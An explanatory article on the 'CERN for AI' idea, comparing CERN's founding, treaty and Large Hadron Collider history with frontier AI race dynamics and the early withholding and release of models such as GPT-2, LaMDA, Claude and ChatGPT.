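# The CERN model for AI, and whether slow, laboratory-based development was ever feasible under competition

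## What "building AI like CERN" means

The CERN model for artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that scientists from many countries should develop the most powerful AI together, in a public laboratory and at the pace of careful research. It is named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954 and that its member governments still fund. Instead, since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a small number of companies have raced to build better models and release them to customers. Some of the people involved say AI should have been developed differently, and researchers and governments still propose laboratories modeled on CERN.

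### Hassabis's account

The best-known advocate is Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, sold it to Google and later took charge of all Google's AI work. He told the Guardian that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that" (interview summarised in Crouse, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, 5 August 2025). He explained this view more fully in April 2026, when Cleo Abram read the line back to him in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO* and asked what the change had gained and lost.

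AlphaFold is a DeepMind program with one job, which is to predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes how it learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades of expensive experiments. The program did not need a mass market. DeepMind ran it on all 200 million proteins known to science and gave the results away.

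The CERN comparison is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis defines as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". One test he suggests is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He told Abram that, for a technology this consequential, the best scientists should ideally collaborate in "a kind of CERN-like effort" and make sure they understand each step. He said this would take "maybe a decade or even two decades longer".

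On his account, the public would not have had to wait that long for benefits. While the careful work on AGI went on, researchers could have used its methods to build many specialised systems like AlphaFold for medicine, energy and materials. This part of the plan matters because without it, twenty more years in the laboratory would mean twenty years without whatever AI might have done for the sick.

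Hassabis gives a mostly technical explanation for why none of this happened. Language turned out to be easier than even the optimists expected. He and his colleagues had thought they might need one to three more breakthroughs, but transformers (a neural-network design from Google researchers) and some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were enough. OpenAI scaled up this approach and released the result, and the industry entered what he calls a "ferocious commercial pressure race", alongside the rivalry between the US and China. This mechanism is usually called race dynamics. Each competitor takes less care because a rival may get there first, even if all of them would prefer a slower contest. In a conversation at Stanford, Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

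This is weak evidence that a slow path existed. Hassabis is recalling an ideal from twenty or thirty years ago, and his answer to Abram includes no budget or list of members. He also credits the race with benefits that his admirers tend to overlook. He says that progress is faster, that ordinary people use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and that society gets used to AI gradually instead of facing AGI as a sudden shock. He adds that developers cannot fully understand their systems until millions of people have stress-tested them. If he is right, this is in tension with the ideal, because a laboratory that doesn't release its systems cannot fully understand each step, however patient it is.

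It is also not entirely clear which years he has in mind. His Guardian remark is about the past and seems to mean that chatbots should have come later. He spoke to Abram about the "latter stages" of building AGI, which he thinks have already begun. At Davos in January 2026, he said he wanted an international CERN equivalent for "the final steps", with philosophers, social scientists and economists taking part. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, reproduces those remarks from Robert Wright's Nonzero newsletter. A shared laboratory could have been given the final steps even if ChatGPT had still been released when it was.

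### Three claims in one comparison

The comparison combines three claims: AI should have advanced slowly, laboratory work should have come before products, and the work should have been one international effort. People who like the idea tend to accept all three together, but each can be true without the other two.

A shortage of components can slow AI development without a laboratory or cooperation between developers. Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that a lack of components, above all memory chips, was holding the industry back, and that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". These components provide compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Compute matters most at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Google DeepMind,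 OpenAI and Anthropic are among the frontier developers, the organisations that build these models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the work of such developers as "increasingly synonymous with large compute budgets". A chip shortage slows all of them while they continue to compete and sell their products.

Laboratory work without a joint effort is roughly what existed before ChatGPT. Hassabis told Abram that the leading laboratories were all experimenting with language models, and that his own side had "fairly equivalent systems" to OpenAI's. Those systems belonged to separate companies, and none of them had to go slowly. Even without releasing a model, a developer can train its successor as fast as the chips allow.

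A joint effort can also aim at speed. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN", as The Next Web (2024) reported. A Belgian think tank welcomed the idea as perhaps the European Union's last chance to join the leaders in AI.

Cooperation and slow development may even conflict. In his interview with Albergotti, Hassabis remembers a field of "only a few dozen researchers" who all knew one another and were mostly good friends. They published freely and built on each other's ideas. Commercial pressure has since made companies secretive, and both Hassabis and Albergotti think the secrecy holds research back. If they are right, a laboratory that restored the old openness would, other things being equal, have sped AI up, so it would have needed a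 separate reason to go slowly.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

GCSP, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, credits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with first floating a "CERN for AI" in public, at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* dates that European research network's own campaign for publicly owned AI infrastructure to 2018. The phrase has since spread to institutions with little in common. A reply under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Simon Institute found fourteen prominent proposals and three existing projects using the label. (The count is second-hand, and the reply's writer drafted it with the chatbot Claude.)

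The most modest version is a very large computer for academics. Pierre Baldi, of the University of California, Irvine, argues that universities cannot study AI at scale by sharing centres with budgets of 10 to 100 million dollars, because they need at least a hundred times as much. He points to CERN's Large Hadron Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope as proof that scientists can organise larger projects.

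European proposals also have industrial goals. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that welcomed von der Leyen's plan, asks for €35 billion over three years so that a European institution can have competitive compute and invent "trustworthy AI". Its later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, includes scaling promising approaches into cutting-edge systems. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens say the aim is technological sovereignty. They complain that the Commission has attached CERN's name to a set of supercomputers and research grants that resemble CERN very little.

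A safety laboratory would study models that other people build. An essay from Chatham House, the British policy institute, describes a body that would produce benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for finding bias. Such a body would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies for access and could learn of problems late.

The most radical version would build frontier AI itself and stop others from doing so. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a proposal to "centralise frontier model training runs in one facility" and distribute the resulting models under the supervision of a monitoring agency. Countries that would not agree to safe practices could not import large numbers of chips. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage also favours pooling frontier work, though he is not sure it is the right overall plan.

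| Meaning of "CERN for AI" | What it would do | Example | Likely effect on the pace of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing for scientists | Give academics machines on the scale of big physics | Baldi | Little, or a slight push forward |
| European effort to catch up | Build advanced AI in Europe | Centre for Future Generations | Faster, since it adds a competitor |
| Safety research laboratory | Test and study companies' models | Chatham House | Little, unless regulators act on its findings |
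| Exclusive builder | Train all frontier models in one place | Future of Life Institute | Slower, if it chooses to be and nobody evades it |

Only the exclusive builder comes close to what Hassabis described to Abram, and even a monopoly laboratory could hurry under political pressure. Hassabis has not always used the comparison in the same way. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* quotes an older remark of his about "a CERN for AGI for international coordination on safety research", which belongs in the row above. According to the post, the politically realistic version, a new laboratory trying to catch up, would do little for safety, while a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would help but is unlikely to happen. This difference also matters for the historical question, because Europe's willingness to pay for a laboratory of its own is poor evidence that the world would have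 accepted an exclusive one.

### Three tests of feasibility

Calling the slow path "feasible" can mean that it was technically possible, that somebody could have afforded it, or that other developers would have kept to it after a rival abandoned it. A common mistake in debates about feasibility is to prove one of these and assume the other two.

The technical test is whether researchers could have made progress and delivered the promised benefits without releasing general-purpose systems to the public. AlphaFold shows that they could do so at least once, but it is less clear how often they could have repeated it. Hassabis and Manyika say these methods suit scientific problems with a vast space of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Hassabis thinks many problems qualify. But few fields have 150,000 worked examples, and he told Abram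 that a protein's structure is only a small part of drug discovery, which takes about ten years per drug. "Maybe cured cancer" expresses a hope about what more projects like AlphaFold would have achieved.

According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), frontier training runs have outgrown academic and open-source budgets, and building the cluster of chips for a run typically costs about ten times as much as the run itself. Every frontier company has had to partner with a large cloud provider. These costs are a reason for governments to pool money, as they did for particle accelerators, but also a reason to expect that AI development would go to whoever could earn the money back from products.

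The remaining test is whether a slow path is stable, meaning that it survives the discovery that one competitor has sped up. A developer may want to race even when it is certain that the others are holding back, because the prize for arriving first is so large. Or it may prefer that everyone go slowly, but race anyway because it cannot tell whether the others are keeping their word. Inspections can help with this mistrust, but they do much less about the desire to arrive first. *Hassabis on the future of AI* records Hassabis's view at Davos that restraint by one company, one nation or even the whole West is "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

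Both the cost and the defection problem get worse over time. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms and cheaper chips make any given level of capability less expensive to reach each year, while frontier models require more and more compute. A laboratory that spent an extra decade or two on AGI would therefore have faced rising costs for its own work and a growing number of outsiders able to repeat its earlier results.

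There are four views on these questions. Some people think slow development was possible, and that developers chose to abandon it when they turned laboratory systems into products. Others think competition had made it impossible, because a cautious developer would only have lost its place to a bolder one. A third group thinks it could have been possible only in a single shared laboratory with no serious rival outside. A fourth doubts that keeping AI in the laboratory longer would have made it any safer, even if slow development had been possible, affordable and stable, because developers discover many faults only when the public uses their systems.

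## How CERN works and why it can be slow

CERN builds machines that none of its member states would pay for alone, and it has mostly worked as fast as their money and its engineering allowed. Fear of what its research might do has had very little effect on its pace.

### A machine no country would buy alone

Particle accelerators collide particles at very high energies so that physicists can study what comes out. In 1947 a new accelerator in California began to produce discoveries that Europeans had no equipment to match. According to Lew Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), no European nation around 1950 seemed willing to pay for a place at the front of the field. Kowarski helped found the laboratory, so his is an insider's history, but *CERN* (2025), written by a historian for Shells and Pebbles, gives the same reason for its founding.

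Politicians wanted visible proof that Europeans could work together after the war. In December 1949, at a cultural conference in Lausanne, the French official Raoul Dautry read out a proposal from the physicist Louis de Broglie for a shared laboratory with more money than any national one. The American physicist Isidor Rabi won UNESCO's support for the idea six months later. Eleven governments signed a provisional agreement in February 1952. The permanent Convention followed on 1 July 1953 and came into force on 29 September 1954.

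CERN's founders chose their field carefully. Atomic energy attracted public money but also secrecy. High-energy physics was close enough to share the prestige and far enough from uranium fission to escape the restrictions. Shells and Pebbles adds that governments would have joined only if the laboratory kept as clear as possible of military and industrial interests. De Broglie had argued similarly in his message that cooperation is easier in science because material and national interests count for less there. Someone who wants to put AI into a shared laboratory can't choose a subject that governments have so little reason to fight over.

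They were also in a hurry. Their advisers recommended two accelerators, one the most powerful in the world and the other smaller and conventional, so that experiments could start early. Excavation in Geneva began in May 1954, four months before the Convention came into force, and the money would have been wasted if governments had failed to ratify it. Kowarski thinks ambition held the project together, because a huge machine excited people more than "international togetherness" did. He describes a "friendly race" with Brookhaven, an American laboratory building a similar machine. Brookhaven had invented the focusing method both designs used, and its physicists still came to Geneva to discuss CERN's plans. CERN finished first, in November 1959.

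### Votes, money and two prohibitions

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), member governments control the laboratory through a Council. Each state sends up to two delegates and has one vote. CERN's *Our Governance* explains that one delegate represents the government and the other represents the country's scientists. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds of the states voting, a new programme needs two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member needs every member's consent. In practice, the Council tries to reach near-unanimity on every decision. It appoints a Director-General, usually for five years, to run the laboratory, and the staff may not take instructions from any government.

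States pay according to their national income. For 2026, CERN lists contributions of 1.232 billion Swiss francs from 25 members. Germany pays 20.4 per cent, the United Kingdom 15.1 and France 13.0. Estonia pays 0.17 per cent, about two million francs, but has the same vote in the Council as Germany. Associate members, including India, Brazil and Pakistan, add another 43 million.

Big contributors have ways to make up for this. In the Finance Committee, a majority must include states that provide at least 51 per cent of all contributions, according to the voting rules printed in CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Big contributors can also threaten to pay less, as Germany and Britain did over the Large Hadron Collider. A state may leave a programme by giving written notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial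 year, unless the Council has set a minimum period. A state that falls far enough behind with its payments loses its vote.

People who praise CERN usually have in mind two rules in Article II of the Convention. The organisation has "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or make them generally available. A less famous clause lets any member withhold information if it thinks that sharing would harm its security. This exception matters little at CERN, since particle collisions rarely affect anyone's security, but members of a laboratory for advanced AI could use it often enough to defeat the publication rule.

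The CERN Convention doesn't require members to give up their own accelerators, and it doesn't provide for inspectors. Several of the larger members had national machines from the start. CERN is therefore a poor precedent for a lab that would be the only builder of frontier AI.

### The Large Hadron Collider from approval to restart

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring 27 kilometres around, under the French-Swiss border, in which two beams of protons collide head-on. It is CERN's biggest project so far and the best example of what slows the organisation down.

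In December 1991 the Council agreed unanimously that the LHC was the right next machine and asked for a full technical and financial proposal within two years (CERN, 1993). The proposal arrived in 1993, and the Council was expected to approve it in June 1994, but Germany and Britain refused. Baroness Blatch, a British minister, told the House of Lords that the problem was financial and that, in particular, the two countries wanted an extra payment from the hosts, France and Switzerland (Hansard, 1994). That November the British government also asked for tight cost controls. CERN (1994) announced on 16 December that the Council had approved the LHC by consensus. The Independent put the machine's price at 2.6 billion francs and called it "essentially a cut-price machine". CERN saved a great deal by reusing its existing tunnel.

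Even so, the members had not agreed to pay for the whole collider at once. CERN was to leave out some of the magnets, run the collider at reduced energy and add the missing magnets later. *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* (Foà, 1995) gave 2008 as the date for full energy, or 2004 if countries outside CERN helped to pay. CERN's managers secured support from Canada, India, Japan and Russia. Meanwhile, Germany demanded a budget cut. Lyn Evans, who led the project, recalls that Britain then demanded a similar one, although its science minister had earlier described the terms as fair and sustainable. By his account, loans were the only solution. In December 1996 the Council decided to build the collider in one stage, with less money and, as the German delegation admitted, "a greater degree of risk".

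By 2001 the accelerator's expected cost had risen to 3.45 billion francs, and CERN was again considering loans and cuts to other research, according to Swissinfo's *Cost of super accelerator explodes*. *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026) reports that CERN reduced its permanent staff by about 800 during construction to absorb the cost.

The safety review was much smaller. Some people feared that collisions in the LHC would create microscopic black holes that might swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. CERN commissioned one study in 2003 and an update in 2008. Both relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, some with more energy than the LHC can produce. If such collisions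 could destroy a planet, they should have done so already.

Critics had a good reply to the simple version of the cosmic-ray safety argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even the fast black holes. Astronomers can see very old stars of these kinds that have survived. Opponents of the collider went to court in Hawaii and Strasbourg but failed to stop it.

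The physics was convincing, but the review was a weak check on the project. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 report worked at CERN, and they finished in June, less than three months before the first beam, when the collider was already built. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later warned that when experts calculate a minute probability of disaster, the chance that their reasoning contains a mistake may be far larger than the number they calculated. Collisions like the LHC's have happened many times in nature, and the survival of old neutron stars is evidence that they are safe. An AI laboratory would be in a worse position because there is no comparable natural evidence about training large models.

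A fault in the machine caused a much longer delay. Protons first went round the ring on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, while engineers were raising the current in one section, an electrical connection between two magnets failed. The LHC's magnets carry enormous currents without resistance, but only while liquid helium keeps them close to absolute zero. An electric arc burned through the helium enclosure, several tonnes of helium escaped, and the pressure tore magnets from their supports. CERN repaired or replaced 53 magnets and added better sensors and more pressure valves. Beams returned in November 2009.

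Thousands of similar connections remained in the ring, so CERN ran the collider at half its design energy in 2010 and planned to stop after 2011 to strengthen them. In January 2011 it postponed the repairs by a year because the machine was performing well and the Higgs boson might be within reach. Physicists had been looking for this particle, the last one missing from the standard theory, for decades. CERN announced the discovery in July 2012 and closed the collider for repairs in February 2013. Its engineers were careful with an expensive machine, but the laboratory was still willing to postpone repairs for a possible discovery.

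### Races in particle physics

CERN had raced to find other particles before the Higgs. In 1976 Carlo Rubbia and two colleagues proposed turning an existing accelerator into a collider of protons and antiprotons to find the W and Z particles, which carry the force behind some kinds of radioactivity. They pitched the idea to both CERN and Fermilab, near Chicago, and CERN took it up first. It rebuilt its largest accelerator and had two of its own teams compete to find the particles. CERN found the W in January 1983 and the Z a few months later. Rubbia and the engineer Simon van der Meer received the Nobel Prize in 1984, only eight years after the proposal.

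The American rival to the LHC was the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), an 83-kilometre ring in Texas designed for about three times the energy. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after construction had begun. CERN approved the LHC fourteen months later, and CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* credits the cancellation with unblocking the decision, since it left the LHC without a competitor at the high-energy frontier. Canelli, a particle physicist, thinks the SSC would probably have found the Higgs years earlier. In her view, the two projects met the same resistance but differed in "the willingness to see the project through". This may give too little credit to the treaty. Congress alone could end the SSC in a budget vote, while a German finance minister who wanted to end the LHC would have had to persuade other governments or withdraw from the project.

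Fermilab kept looking for the Higgs with its older Tevatron collider until September 2011, but the US government declined to pay for more time. Its physicists published their last strong hints of the particle two days before CERN announced the discovery.

The next contest has been between Europe and China. CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider (FCC), a 91-kilometre ring. In May 2026 the Council unanimously made it part of the European strategy. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) says CERN's management must find the political support and the money before that decision. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost at about €16 billion and expects hard negotiations. A CERN brochure gives 15 billion francs, roughly twelve years of the members' present contributions. *Projet FCC du CERN* (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026) looks back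 on four months of public debate in France, which covered the environment and the effects on the region as well as the science. If all this goes well, the collider might run by the end of the 2040s.

China's version is the Circular Electron–Positron Collider (CEPC), which would cost 38 billion yuan. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Fabiola Gianotti, then the head of CERN, called it "in direct competition with CERN". The Chinese Academy of Sciences left it out of the national plan for 2026 to 2030. In CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025), Wang Yifang, who leads the study, said his team would apply again in 2030 unless Europe approves the FCC first, in which case "we will seek to join FCC, and give up CEPC".

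It is hard to imagine the head of an AI company saying this. In particle physics, the losers of a race often work on the winner's machine, as the Americans did when they put about half a billion dollars into the LHC. They can do this because the results are public and the prize is mostly credit. A second collider with the same abilities would also add little, and the FCC's opponents argue that it is excessive if China can do similar work more cheaply. A strong rival can therefore make it harder to raise money for a collider, whereas in AI a rival's success has tended to persuade investors to spend more.

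### Caution, or cost and engineering?

The LHC took eighteen years to get from the Council's first agreement to sustained operation in 2009. Most of the arguments in those years were about who should pay, and most of the remaining time went to design, construction and repairs. The safety review, the step closest to what people want from a cautious AI laboratory, did not delay the collider.

CERN's long procedure was designed to find out whether a machine is worth building, will work and is affordable, not whether a discovery would be dangerous. The Scientific Policy Committee judges the scientific merit of each proposal, engineers write detailed designs, and governments have years in which to ask questions. One could see this as a kind of caution, and an AI laboratory with the same habits would release fewer half-understood systems than a start-up does. But CERN's leaders went fast when they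 had the money and a clear target, as with the W and Z bosons.

CERN's treaty alone therefore wouldn't be enough to achieve Hassabis's ideal of understanding each step before taking the next. A laboratory with the same treaty, plenty of chips and a close rival might well hurry. Its founders would have to add rules to keep it slow, such as one letting a committee stop a training run for safety reasons, and CERN has no tested example of such a power for them to copy.

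### The comparison with AI

| Feature | Particle physics at CERN | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Nobody buys particle collisions | Companies sell access to their models |
| Military value | Very little, by the founders' choice | High, and governments know it |
| Groups able to build a leading system | One or two in the world at a time | Several, mostly in the US and China |
| Cost of entry | Billions, and decades of construction | Billions at the frontier, less each year for any given ability |
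| Staff pay | Public salary scales | Salaries and shares that can reach millions a year |
| Publication | Required by treaty | Companies keep much of their work secret |
| Copying the product | Takes another tunnel | A trained model is a file |

AI differs from particle physics on every point, and the differences reinforce one another. A physicist who is tired of CERN's procedures can't find a better collider elsewhere, so the laboratory keeps good people on public salaries. An AI researcher can easily move to another employer, and the pay can be very high. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a non-profit laboratory with no significant product. Chatham House expects a public AI institute to have trouble attracting and keeping researchers, especially if its systems lag behind those of companies. A deliberately slow institute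 would fall behind them, which would make recruitment harder.

Particle physics and AI both cost billions, but the LHC also took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers about a decade to design and build. Chatham House points out that AI processors are modular, so a new institute could add computing power much faster. Nobody has built a second machine of the same energy since the LHC started, but a slow AI laboratory could not count on such a long lead.

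Membership is another weak point of the CERN model, though its supporters often present it as a strength. CERN reconciled recent enemies, included communist Yugoslavia and exchanged scientists with the Soviet Union. But the two superpowers stayed outside and built their own accelerators, and the eastern European countries that UNESCO invited in 1951 did not reply. A CERN for AI that was meant to slow the frontier would need the US and China as members from the beginning. Russia was only an observer at CERN when relations broke down and the Council suspended its status in March 2022, and particle physics carried on without much trouble. If the US or China left an AI laboratory, that country could keep building frontier models at home.

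The comparison works better for specialised scientific systems. In October 2026 CERN and the French company Mistral agreed to build a "Large Physics Model", trained on billions of simulated LHC collisions, to help physicists identify particles. The two partners gave no budget or timetable (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*). The project resembles AlphaFold, and few people outside the field would want to steal it. But CERN still went to a company for help with the AI.

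The duty to publish might be the hardest of CERN's rules to carry over to AI. CERN has already applied it to software that many people wanted, the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web there in 1989 so that physicists could share information, and in April 1993 CERN put the software in the public domain, where anyone could copy it for free. Berners-Lee left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the next year, companies were soon competing to sell browsers, and CERN had no say in how fast the web grew or what people did with it. The decision was generous and probably right for the web, but a laboratory that published a dangerous AI model the same way could not take it back.

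## The view that AI could have stayed in the laboratory longer

People who think AI could have stayed in the laboratory longer usually have in mind something less formal than the treaty CERN needed before it could build anything. Between 2019 and 2022, several companies kept language models from the public, although no law or agreement required them to. On this view, the companies could have continued this for years, and the practice ended because a few executives at OpenAI made a decision they could have made differently.

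The case depends largely on how small the field was. Only a handful of groups had the money and staff to train large models, and their researchers mostly knew one another, so an informal understanding would have needed only a few people to agree. Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive proposed over dinner that if either OpenAI or DeepMind came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should then collaborate. Rivals could therefore at least discuss cooperating, but Hassabis, who now says that scientists should ideally have built AGI together, preferred to carry on alone.

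Hassabis was already urging patience before ChatGPT came out. In an interview a few weeks earlier, which Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He compared some people in his field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material".

### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2 was an OpenAI model that could continue a piece of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It withheld the full version, which was about twelve times as large. OpenAI's reason, as quoted by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, was that people might use the model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language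 at scale".

OpenAI then published a medium model in May, a larger one in August and the full one in November, an approach called staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, the gaps between releases gave researchers time to study the risks and benefits as the models got bigger.

Other groups mostly went along with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a copy of the full model. Two other teams had adopted staged release for their own models. According to CSET, an independent researcher named Conor Leahy announced that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but he kept it private after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. OpenAI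 concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible."

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model is probably the best evidence for this view, but it lasted only nine months and covered only one model. OpenAI explained in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a survey had also found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, at 6.91 points out of 10 against 6.72. By then other developers had released larger models, and NVIDIA had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters.

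### Google's unreleased chatbots

In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) describes a test in which crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79 per cent on the two questions and people averaged 86 per cent. Google offered no public demonstration, citing the difficulty of making the model safe and unbiased.

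Other companies also limited access to their models. A week later, Clark (2020) noted in *Import AI 183* that Microsoft had announced a chatbot called DialoGPT without an interface for people to try it, and that NVIDIA had released no part of its large model.

According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a republished Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, the team behind Google's Meena chatbot asked for a limited release like OpenAI's. Management refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Two of Meena's builders, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, gave it more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed two prerecorded LaMDA conversations at a conference in May 2021. The company considered a release at the next year's conference but decided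 against it, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who caused controversy by claiming that LaMDA was sentient. There were also technical reasons to wait, as Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) called the work on measuring safety "very early".

The public could not talk freely to a Google chatbot of this kind until March 2023, more than three years after the Meena announcement. Google had mixed motives for this long delay. Executives worried about the company's reputation and about search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue. A company that holds back a product to protect its search business will probably release it once a competitor threatens that business.

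Google also failed to keep the people who knew how to build LaMDA. Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, but he would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, which let the public talk to role-playing chatbots the next year.

### The first Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, trained a chatbot called Claude before ChatGPT existed but did not release it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2026 interview quoted by NDTV that "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race", leaving too little time to build such systems safely. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that Claude's training ended in the summer of 2022, while a Reuters report carried by Inside Retail dates the first version to early 2022. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the race Amodei feared, so it had waited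 somewhere between eight months and a little over a year.

Claude is a purer case of holding back a model than GPT-2 or LaMDA because Anthropic gave up an obvious commercial opportunity to avoid speeding up the whole field. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amodei has called the decision "very commercially expensive". He told Perrigo that he suspected it was right but "not totally clear-cut". The story comes mostly from Anthropic, which gained a reputation for caution from it.

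All three companies kept working on their models while withholding them. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Google turned Meena into LaMDA, and Anthropic continued its internal tests. This supports the claim that laboratory work could come before products, but it is little evidence that anyone was willing to develop AI slowly.

### AlphaFold as another way to succeed

Waiting is easier for a company that can show its worth in some other way, and advocates of keeping AI in the laboratory longer point to AlphaFold. Abram says that finding one protein's structure used to take years and hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Hassabis and Manyika, an average protein could fold into roughly 10^300 shapes, far too many to try one by one. AlphaFold learned which shapes were plausible and searched only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

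AlphaFold was also fast. The usual practice was to set up a server to which scientists sent proteins one at a time. In a 2021 meeting, Hassabis worked out on his phone that DeepMind could simply predict the structures of all 200 million known proteins. At ten seconds each, this would take one machine about 63 years, or 63 machines about a year.

Hassabis told Abram that more than three million scientists now use AlphaFold. Some teams combined its predictions with experimental data to work out the structure of the nuclear pore complex, the gateway through which material enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. Research on malaria and Chagas disease has little funding because most of the patients are poor, and free protein structures let researchers go straight to looking for drugs.

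Investors will pay for some of this work too. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Hassabis spun out of Google in 2021, raised $2.1 billion in 2026, according to Fortune. He said it needs more compute, though less than an AGI laboratory does. But Isomorphic raised this money during a boom that ChatGPT started, and nobody knows what investors would have offered without it. Results also come slowly. In April 2026 the company had 18 or 19 drug programmes, and Hassabis was still hoping to see dozens of drugs that AlphaFold had helped with "in a few years' time".

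AlphaFold made slower development attractive to DeepMind, which already had a wealthy parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable scientific success, and more scientific work at DeepMind would not have stopped either of them from releasing a chatbot. Scientific research was a good use of AI and has continued alongside the race since 2022, but it could have replaced the race only if every capable company had preferred it.

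### ChatGPT

OpenAI spent most of 2022 preparing a new model, GPT-4, for release early the next year. In mid-November, executives told employees to release a chatbot in two weeks, using an improved version of GPT-3. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints a New York Times column in which Kevin Roose described the decision. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage them with their own chatbots, and thought users' feedback would help improve GPT-4. According to the Reuters report, rumours about Anthropic's chatbot spurred Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to act.

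OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so quietly that many employees outside the project did not notice. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a staff betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. After two months it had more than 30 million.

Hassabis told Abram that even OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a kind of research experiment and did not realise how popular it would be. "I think none of us did," he added. He explained that people who build a system are so aware of its flaws that they overlook what others could already do with it. In AI Business' *Google DeepMind CEO on AGI, OpenAI and Beyond* (2024), he said Google had thought chatbots needed to be "100 times more accurate" before release.

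He seems right about the size of the audience. But if Amodei's account is accurate, at least one executive had foreseen that a release could start a race between companies and acted on it.

Within weeks, Google's management declared a "code red" and sped up many of the company's AI products. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Google's top lawyer then had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to give up their usual caution. According to the newspaper, the company's whole agenda changed in nine days.

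On 6 February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Both companies' previews contained factual errors. Bing also had disturbing conversations with some users, so Microsoft limited the length of chats. Google said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

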